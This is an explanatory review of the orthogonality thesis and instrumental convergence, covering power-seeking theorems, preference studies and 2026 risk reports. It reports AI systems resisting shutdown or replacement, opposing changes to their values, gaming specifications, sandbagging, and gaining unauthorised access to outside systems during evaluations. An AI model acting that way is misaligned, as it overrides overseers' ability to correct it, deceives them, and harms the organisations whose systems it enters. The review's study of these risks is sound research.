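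Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider that thought and reject it. Until it changes its mind, it can only judge whether another goal is better by the standard of its present goal. A paperclip maker considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its old goal.

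Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström admits that he is partly assuming what he needs to prove. His reply works only if a machine can have a stable final goal, which would be impossible if there were moral facts that any intelligent agent would discover and be moved by. He doubts that such facts exist, but he doesn't rule them out.

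His reply also suits a machine with one clearly defined goal better than it suits people, who often don't know what they ultimately want. Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, but the new goals aren't always better. Kaczynski thought about his goals for years and wrote a manifesto of about 35,000 words to justify them. Human general intelligence, including the ability to reflect, is clearly compatible with wanting to hurt people.

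### Do intelligence and values come as a package?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, disputes the separation of intelligence from goals. With about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns per game, chess has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. Real life offers far more possibilities, so no agent can check them all. An intelligent agent has to know what is relevant before it starts calculating. Animals get this knowledge from values that evolution gave them, such as an aversion to bitter food, which is often poisonous. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start.

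He thinks much the same is true of language models, which learn what a sensible next step looks like from human writing and absorb the values it reflects. Someone who asked a model to design an efficient paperclip factory wouldn't get a plan to use human flesh as raw material, because nothing people write about factories would make that plausible. He concludes that the thesis doesn't apply to language models.

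This is a reasonable account of how today's models acquire their values, though he underestimates how much human writing describes crimes and conspiracies. But it is mostly a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are *likely*. A language model that had absorbed decent values from its training would belong with the 400 intelligent and good agents in Population A.

Heylighen's one argument against the possibility of a brilliant paperclip maker is that a machine with a single rigid goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because it would lack the many other values that help people ignore what is irrelevant. Chess programs are some evidence against this. They can't check 10⁸⁸ games either, so they use shortcuts to select which moves to examine, and all those shortcuts serve the single goal of winning. Programmers have even adapted strong chess programs to play a variant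 in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. The real world is much harder than chess, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that a machine can pick out what is relevant without a rich set of values.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She argues against a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which Yudkowsky describes in *Orthogonality Thesis*. The weak form of the thesis says that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that creating such an agent involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky argues that if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning.

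Taylor rejects both the strong form and the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones. On Bostrom's graph, this relationship would be a slanted line.

One of Taylor's reasons is that intelligent agents tend to remove inconsistencies. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay ten pence for each swap to a drink they prefer. A trader could repeat the three swaps forever and collect thirty pence each round. An intelligent agent would probably notice and change its preferences. Another reason is that learning changes the concepts that an agent's goals depend on. A man who wants to please the river spirit has to want something else once he stops believing in spirits. She suspects that even "paperclip"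 is a natural category mainly for minds of about human intelligence.

She also doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs and goals. Someone who always carries an umbrella may think that rain is 25% likely and rate getting wet as a loss of 8, or think that it is 50% likely and rate getting wet as a loss of 4. The expected loss is 2 either way, so an observer who saw only the umbrella couldn't tell which was true. If intelligence improves beliefs, and nobody can separate beliefs exactly from goals, it is hard to be sure that the goals have stayed the same.

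These are good reasons to expect some relationship between intelligence and goals, but not to expect that it favours kindness. The values of Street's Caligula are already consistent. Taylor says her view doesn't imply that superintelligent AI would be good, and she accepts that something like a paperclip maker seems possible. One commenter on her essay concluded that the weak form of the thesis survives her arguments, which seems right.

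### Possible minds and trained minds

The most practical objection is that developers train particular systems on particular data to do what customers want, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways this could produce a strong link between intelligence and friendly goals. For example, almost all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and it may be no harder to build than any other kind. Or the easiest way to make a machine understand social behaviour may be to give it some real sense of social responsibility.

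Training could also favour some combinations of ability and goal because others are too demanding to run. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that a system able to pursue every goal equally well would need an impractical amount of computation. A taxi driver who works in one city can memorise its short cuts, while a driver who might have to work anywhere must plan each route from a map. Real systems are likely to be in between, with some of their skills tied to the goals they have practised. This makes some combinations much more likely than others, though it doesn't indicate whether the goals in the likelier ones are good.

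Bostrom and Armstrong anticipated some of this. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent AI a particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals and have to work on the goals directly.

That warning matters most before anyone has tested a system. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states it carefully as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or the moral good. A developer who knows only that a new model is very intelligent therefore can't rule out that its goals are terrible, but the thesis gives no reason to think they probably are.

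## Can an intelligent agent be dangerous without meaning harm?

Many researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe don't expect it to be malevolent. In a 2015 online question-and-answer session, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He compared a superintelligent machine to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way.

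Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes a grimmer example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and identified millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The machine is pursuing a goal that nearly everybody shares, but its instructions didn't include protecting the people it would experiment on. Fiction has similar villains, such as HAL 9000, which kills astronauts to protect its mission.

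### The same means to different ends

The theory of instrumental convergence suggests that the problem with Russell's machine extends beyond one badly worded request, because agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

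In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained the idea with a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play while it is turned off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It could play better with more computing power, so it will try to break into other machines. Without careful design, he said, it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Bostrom later listed five goals that a wide range of agents would share. The table shows how each would help the paperclip maker, usually called the paperclip maximiser.

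| Instrumental goal | How it helps a paperclip maximiser | When an agent might not pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It can make more paperclips if it is still running next year. | A copy of it could carry on the work. |
| Keeping its final goal | If it came to prefer staples, it would make fewer paperclips. | Others will trust it only if it adopts a different goal. |
| Greater intelligence | It would plan better and make fewer mistakes. | It can get reliable advice more cheaply. |
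| Better technology | It could make more paperclips from the same steel. | The technology would cost more to develop than it saved. |
| More resources | It could use extra metal, energy and computers to make paperclips. | Powerful rivals already control them. |

A modest goal wouldn't necessarily make the machine safe. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the AI has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop.

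An AI that bears people no malice could still have two reasons to harm them. They might switch it off, and they are made of material it could use. Yudkowsky's well-known version of the second point is that such an AI would neither hate nor love people, but could use their atoms for something else.

An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi could behave well for a long time, because it would cooperate with people as long as cooperation led to more digits. Bostrom warns that its behaviour would change immediately if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. It might then look exactly like an evil genius to its victims, although its final goal would be the same as before.

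Because of instrumental convergence, intelligence might also contribute to harm without changing an agent's final goals. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising which instrumental goals would help them. For example, a less intelligent paperclip maker might never realise that being switched off would stop production.

### A machine with four possible futures

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. A much smaller model shows the main idea. Suppose a machine can either let an engineer switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and then make paperclips, count grains of sand or calculate pi.

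Suppose also that we know nothing about the machine's preferences, so every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 rankings. Being off comes first in 6 of them, and the machine then lets the engineer switch it off. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the rankings, its favourite outcome is one of the three that require it to stay on, so it stays on.

The machine in this model usually stays on because most of the outcomes it might want require it to, not because it fears death or wants to defeat the engineer. Being off is as likely to be its favourite outcome as any of the others. If staying on made 99 outcomes available instead of three, the machine would stay on 99% of the time.

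Turner and colleagues define the power of a position roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the machine in the small model gives each outcome a random score between 0 and 1, the average score for being off is 0.5, while the average for the best of the other three outcomes is 0.75. Staying on therefore gives the machine more power.

Their general result applies to environments where one choice leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything the other choice offers. For any assignment of rewards to outcomes, the choice with more options is at least as good as the other in at least half of the ways to shuffle those rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this share to at least three quarters for avoiding shutdown in a small example environment.

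The same reasoning applies to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, going right scores better under most possible reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system. This is because a player who survives can still reach thousands of different situations, whereas dying leads only to one final screen.

These theorems describe agents that, unlike real AI systems, always choose perfectly in a finite environment. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that developers usually try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

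The small model also includes no penalty for staying on. If the machine lost 0.25 on the same scale from 0 to 1 by resisting the engineer, perhaps because resisting damaged some of its equipment, it would stay on only about half the time. With a loss of 0.5, it would stay on about 27% of the time.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't make anything want to dominate. He says people often have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is competitive, and people evolved in groups where high status brought advantages. Engineers design AI systems for particular purposes, so an AI needn't have any such desire.

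Similarly, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in ruling each other. Research on personality fits this view, since even among humans, more intelligent people aren't more psychopathic on average.

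This is a strong argument against expecting a real Skynet to turn on humanity out of hatred or ambition. It is weaker against instrumental convergence, because the machine in the four-outcome model has no drive to dominate and still usually avoids the off switch. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a built-in survival instinct, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

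Pinker also has a more direct reply to Russell's examples. He doubts that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world but so stupid that it misunderstood a request for paperclips. Thorstad put a similar example to GPT-4o, an older language model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because it would want to save lives without causing needless harm.

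This suggests that language models don't take instructions as literally as Russell's machine does. That is more reassuring about badly worded requests than about bad goals, because according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue other goals. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also only limited evidence of what it would do in practice.

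Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's example of a chess robot. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the moves and positions its programmers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to break into another computer. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which became far stronger than any human without resisting being switched off. It is less relevant to newer AI agents that can use files, email and the internet, because their possible actions include almost anything a person could do at a computer.

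### How strong is the pull towards power?

Even if power would be useful to most agents, they may not try to get it. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he probably won't try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, a superintelligent machine that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to take over the world first, because that would delay the milk.

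Gallow examines which of Bostrom's five goals an agent would pursue if its desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who gives a random score to every way the world could turn out and chooses the action with the highest expected score. If Sia makes only one decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, such as wiping out humanity and dancing the Macarena.

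When Sia has a series of decisions to make, her random desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow her more choices later. In many situations, she also tends to keep her current desires. Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources.

The machine in the four-outcome model stays on three times in four because of the tendency to prefer more choices. But the option that leaves more choices open isn't always the safer one. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Playing could give her more choices later, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

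Gallow also points out that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the tendencies he found "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligent machine.

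His argument works better against the claim that almost any agent would seek power than against the worry about paperclip maximisers. Sia's random scores cover everything about the world, including her own actions, so she may happen to dislike seizing power as much as she likes what it would bring. A paperclip maximiser cares about its own actions only as ways to make paperclips, so only the resources and risks involved would hold it back.

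Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its final goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect them, while Gallow found some tendency to do so even in an agent with random desires.

Thorstad thinks that the usefulness of power to an AI isn't enough to show that the AI would cause a catastrophe. He would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise have several goals that restrain each other. To show that it is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that it wants power enough to permanently take control away from humanity.

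He also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose that instead of being off, the machine in the four-outcome model could choose among six harmless dreams, such as counting sheep. Six of the nine outcomes would then be dreams, so a machine with random preferences would let the engineer put it to sleep two times in three.

Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If adding dreams would work, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless. If it wouldn't, because an intelligent machine would see that the dreams are all much the same, the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what a machine will do. Adding dreams probably wouldn't work, so the figure of three in four helps explain how instrumental reasons arise, but it isn't an estimate for any real machine.

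### What mathematics can prove about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to work out how much of the claim can be defended against such objections. He assumes that an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value, by its own standards, and makes a finite number of choices that lead to a finite number of outcomes. He also assumes that we know almost nothing about its final goals, except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

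Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. He proves that an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

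In real choices, gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will prefer in every case. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two abilities. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a one-in-three chance each, or it can raise one outcome's chance to one in two, leaving the others with one in six each.

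| Type of agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes good and one bad | 100% | 83% |
| Finds one outcome good and three bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please would rather boost the good one. Which ability gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on what it wants.

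This problem largely disappears if an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would find that attractive, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about AI that is far more capable than everyone around it. It is much less informative about an AI with powerful rivals, because trying to seize power would be risky and the AI might lose other things it wants.

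An agent can also gain power in this sense without taking any from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and won't give way. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that even an AI that wanted a great deal of power might cooperate with people on Earth if that were the fastest way to build up its abilities and become independent in space.

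### From thought experiments to real agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR judged in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them, which isn't a malevolent motive.

The break-in fits the theory fairly well, because information about scoring is useful to almost any agent trying to score well. But one incident can't show how often AI agents behave this way.

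*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models resisted attempts to shut them down or replace them. Researchers designed these experiments to provoke such behaviour, in some cases by removing the harmless ways for a model to achieve its goal. Chin attributes the results to the combination of a goal, access to tools and awareness of the situation, and finds no evidence of a survival instinct like an animal's. In one set of experiments, models from different companies behaved very differently under the same conditions, probably because their developers had trained them differently.

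## Do more capable AI models have worse goals?

If training explains why some models resist being shut down and others don't, capability may have little to do with it. Researchers can test this better on AI models than on people, because a company can train small and large models with the same design on similar text, while nobody can raise a child's IQ and leave everything else about the child unchanged. Researchers can also let a model reason step by step or make it answer at once, and ask it the same question a hundred times. In place of IQ, they usually use a model's score on difficult tasks, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to chemistry.

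The test is still imperfect, because researchers have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour, which can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model could have run the same commands because it believed the evaluators or because it didn't care whether its targets were real. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration was to blame rather than misaligned goals, a statement the company later walked back.

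Comparing finished products also makes it hard to tell whether a difference in behavior comes from capability or from safety training. A company's most capable model is usually its newest, and its developers have usually given it different safety training from earlier models.

If misbehaviour does rise with capability, one explanation is that greater capability gives a model worse goals, even with the same training. Another is that capability reveals goals that training already gave the model. For example, training might teach a small model to value high scores over honest work, but the model might not be skilled enough to cheat until its developers made it larger. Or training may determine a model's goals, and capability may only make those goals matter more. In that case, capability and bad behaviour should have no fixed relation across developers, and changing a model's training should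 change its behaviour even if its capability stays the same.

### What models prefer as they become more capable

Choosing between two outcomes takes much less skill than carrying out a crime, so a small model should be able to express a nasty preference almost as easily as a large one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and required them to choose one from each pair. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers also asked each question with the options swapped, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

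They then gave each outcome a score, called its utility, so that outcomes with higher scores won more of the comparisons. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. If such scores predict most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

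More capable models had more coherent preferences. A cycle of preferences, like that of the tea drinker who would keep paying a trader to swap drinks, is a sign of incoherence. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

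Coherent preferences aren't necessarily good ones, as Street's Caligula shows, so what the models preferred matters more. Mazeika and colleagues rated the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. More capable models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, which depends on physical force, although a few capable models were exceptions. Models moderately liked outcomes that gave an AI other kinds of power, and this preference didn't change with capability. This is evidence against the idea that capability worsens goals, since an evil genius would presumably want the power to force people to do things.

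More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. This fits Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents would try to keep their final goals. Such opposition could make bad values harder to correct, but it doesn't show that the models' values were worse, because an agent with good values has just as much reason to keep them.

The most alarming results concern individual models. Mazeika and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. This method can turn a mild preference into a large ratio if the number of lives has little effect on a model's utilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that saving ten times as many people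 raises the utility by only 0.5, and that saving Japanese people scores 0.5 more than saving the same number of Americans. The calculated exchange rate is then ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet if each utility has a variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese person over one American only 64% of the time. That bias is still objectionable, but it is much milder than wanting Americans to die.

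As models from different developers became more capable, their preferences also became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. If so, how values change with capability depends on what that text contains. The study covers only stated preferences, and a model might choose differently when it has a real task to finish.

### Steady aims or a hot mess?

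An evil genius has to stick to a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Error can be split into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. A courier who takes every parcel to the same wrong house has high bias, while one who takes each to a different wrong house has high variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A stable malevolent goal would show up as bias.

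Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures were. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less coherently, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

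"More incoherent" is easy to misread, because it describes a share of the error rather than an amount. The table gives an invented example.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 6 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Larger model | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, even though it makes fewer errors of both kinds. A developer would obviously prefer it.

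These results are evidence against the idea that models pursue bad goals more and more consistently as they become more capable. But nearly all the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded the models for roughly the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, greater capability would remove the other errors and leave a model that consistently pursues what its training rewarded. That would fit the view that training determines a model's goal. The models they tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that newer agents can sometimes pursue an unintended goal over many steps.

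### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The best evidence that capability makes models behave worse comes from economic games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. The public goods game is the shared-pot game in which researchers once thought hurried people gave more, but here each player contributes everything or nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another. The table shows the averages from 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it.

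| Models | Cooperated in public goods game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

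The reasoning models were less generous in every comparison. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o itself reason in steps, which rules out differences between models as the cause. With fifteen steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%.

The size of the effect varied greatly, however. Reasoning nearly eliminated cooperation in Google's models but hardly affected it in Claude. In the public goods game, Claude with reasoning cooperated far more often than DeepSeek V3 without it. These differences between developers make more sense if training affects the goals a model reasons towards than if capability alone determines how selfish it is.

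Not cooperating was also the more profitable choice in these games, so a model that treats a game as a maths problem of maximising its own points will keep the money. That is selfish, or perhaps just a misjudgement of what the experimenters wanted, but it isn't malevolent. In other games, players could pay to punish someone who had behaved unfairly. An agent that enjoyed hurting others might do this often, but o1 did it less than GPT-4o. When the victim was a third party, o1 punished the offender in 59% of trials and GPT-4o in 98%. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping others rather than attacking them. However, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models punished more with reasoning in some of the games.

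Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

Proto and colleagues found the opposite in people. The more intelligent groups learned to cooperate when a game was likely to continue. One possible reason for the difference is that Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that the game would be repeated. They said only that "future interactions are uncertain", so o1 had little reason to build goodwill with its partners.

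### Misbehaviour and capability in newer models

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (August 2026) compared capability with misbehaviour in a more realistic setting. Twelve leading models ran simulated vending businesses and emailed each other. The study ranked the models on capability, measured by how much profit each made when it ran a business alone, and on how often their emails were misaligned. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.07.

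This is weak evidence because it covers only 12 models, and the true correlation could easily be as strong as 0.5 in either direction. But the researchers also checked whether more capable models sent their misaligned emails mainly to less capable ones, which might be easier victims, and found no sign of it.

Capability seems to help models understand what people want. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports how well 14 models could identify the task a user had in mind. Capability accounted for 43% of the differences between models on one set of tasks and 50% on another. Another 39% on each set came from something unrelated to capability, and models that were strong in this respect in one area tended to be strong in it in others.

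This result gives some support to Pinker's doubts that a brilliant machine would misunderstand simple requests. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a con artist also needs to know what people want. But it suggests that capability doesn't guarantee even a basic part of serving users well, and that developers have to measure that part separately.

### Changing the training while capability stays the same

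Researchers can also reverse the test by changing a model's training and checking that its capability stays about the same. This check is necessary because a damaged model can look misaligned. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact may give a false answer that looks like a lie.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares matched pairs of models after further training. One model in each pair was trained on examples meant to cause misalignment, and the other on harmless examples. The models were then tested for behaviours including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On average, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose by 0.261 in the models trained on harmful examples and fell by 0.023 in the others. The training affected capability by similar amounts in both groups, so lost capability can't explain the large difference made by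 the content of the examples.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to give answers that contradicted what they had already learned. This made the models misaligned, but their MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original. They scored five to eight points lower on instruction following than models trained on the true answers. The paper checked capability for only two facts, one about Brexit and one about the Cannabis Act, and the models' willingness to help with harmful requests rose for only one of them.

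These experiments are the clearest support for the view that training determines a model's goals. They show that a model can become much worse behaved without becoming more capable, which evil genius stories would not lead anyone to expect. They don't show that capability has no effect of its own. To test that, researchers would have to give models of many sizes the same training, including safety training, and compare their behaviour on tasks all of them can do. Companies have the means to do this but rarely have a commercial reason to.

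### What developers and evaluators found in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra might seem to show that goals get worse as capability grows. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

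But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If capability had caused the problems, a successor at least as capable should have had them too, and OpenAI would presumably have shelved it as well. The release suggests that the company found a way to reduce the problems without giving up capability, though outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how the two models' training and test results differed.

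Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's new model for specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose, and overreach means going beyond what the user authorised. An agent that wants to finish a task or get a high score could do all three without wishing anyone harm. If these faults became more common as models improved, that would fit the idea that capability reveals goals acquired in training. Rewarding a model for high scores could teach it to value the scores, and a more capable model has more ways to get them dishonestly.

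In its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Google also considered whether the model could tell that it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose. Either would make it harder to measure how misbehaviour changes with capability. A more capable model may be better at hiding what it does, so even a clear fall in detected misbehaviour from one model to the next would not prove that goals had improved.

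Anthropic's risk assessments have become slightly less reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's models of summer 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is.

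The risk rating for AI models can rise even if their goals stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment on several claims, including that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The overall risk could therefore rise because the models had become more capable or the safeguards had turned out to be weaker.

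METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly brief and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

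Anthropic's case rests partly on the claim that its models lack strong hidden capabilities, and that reassurance may not last as models improve. Google, for example, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work. In November, METR (2026) judged a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer or person can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research, even though the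 catastrophic risk from them was low.

Anthropic says that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and lists this as a limitation of its analysis. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect tendencies to change suddenly towards malevolence in particular. But models could become more dangerous even if their goals didn't get worse. If a model that now cheats on tests became much more capable and kept the same goals, it could cheat in ways that caused far more damage, and its developers would have more trouble noticing.

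## Do villains in fiction affect how AI models behave?

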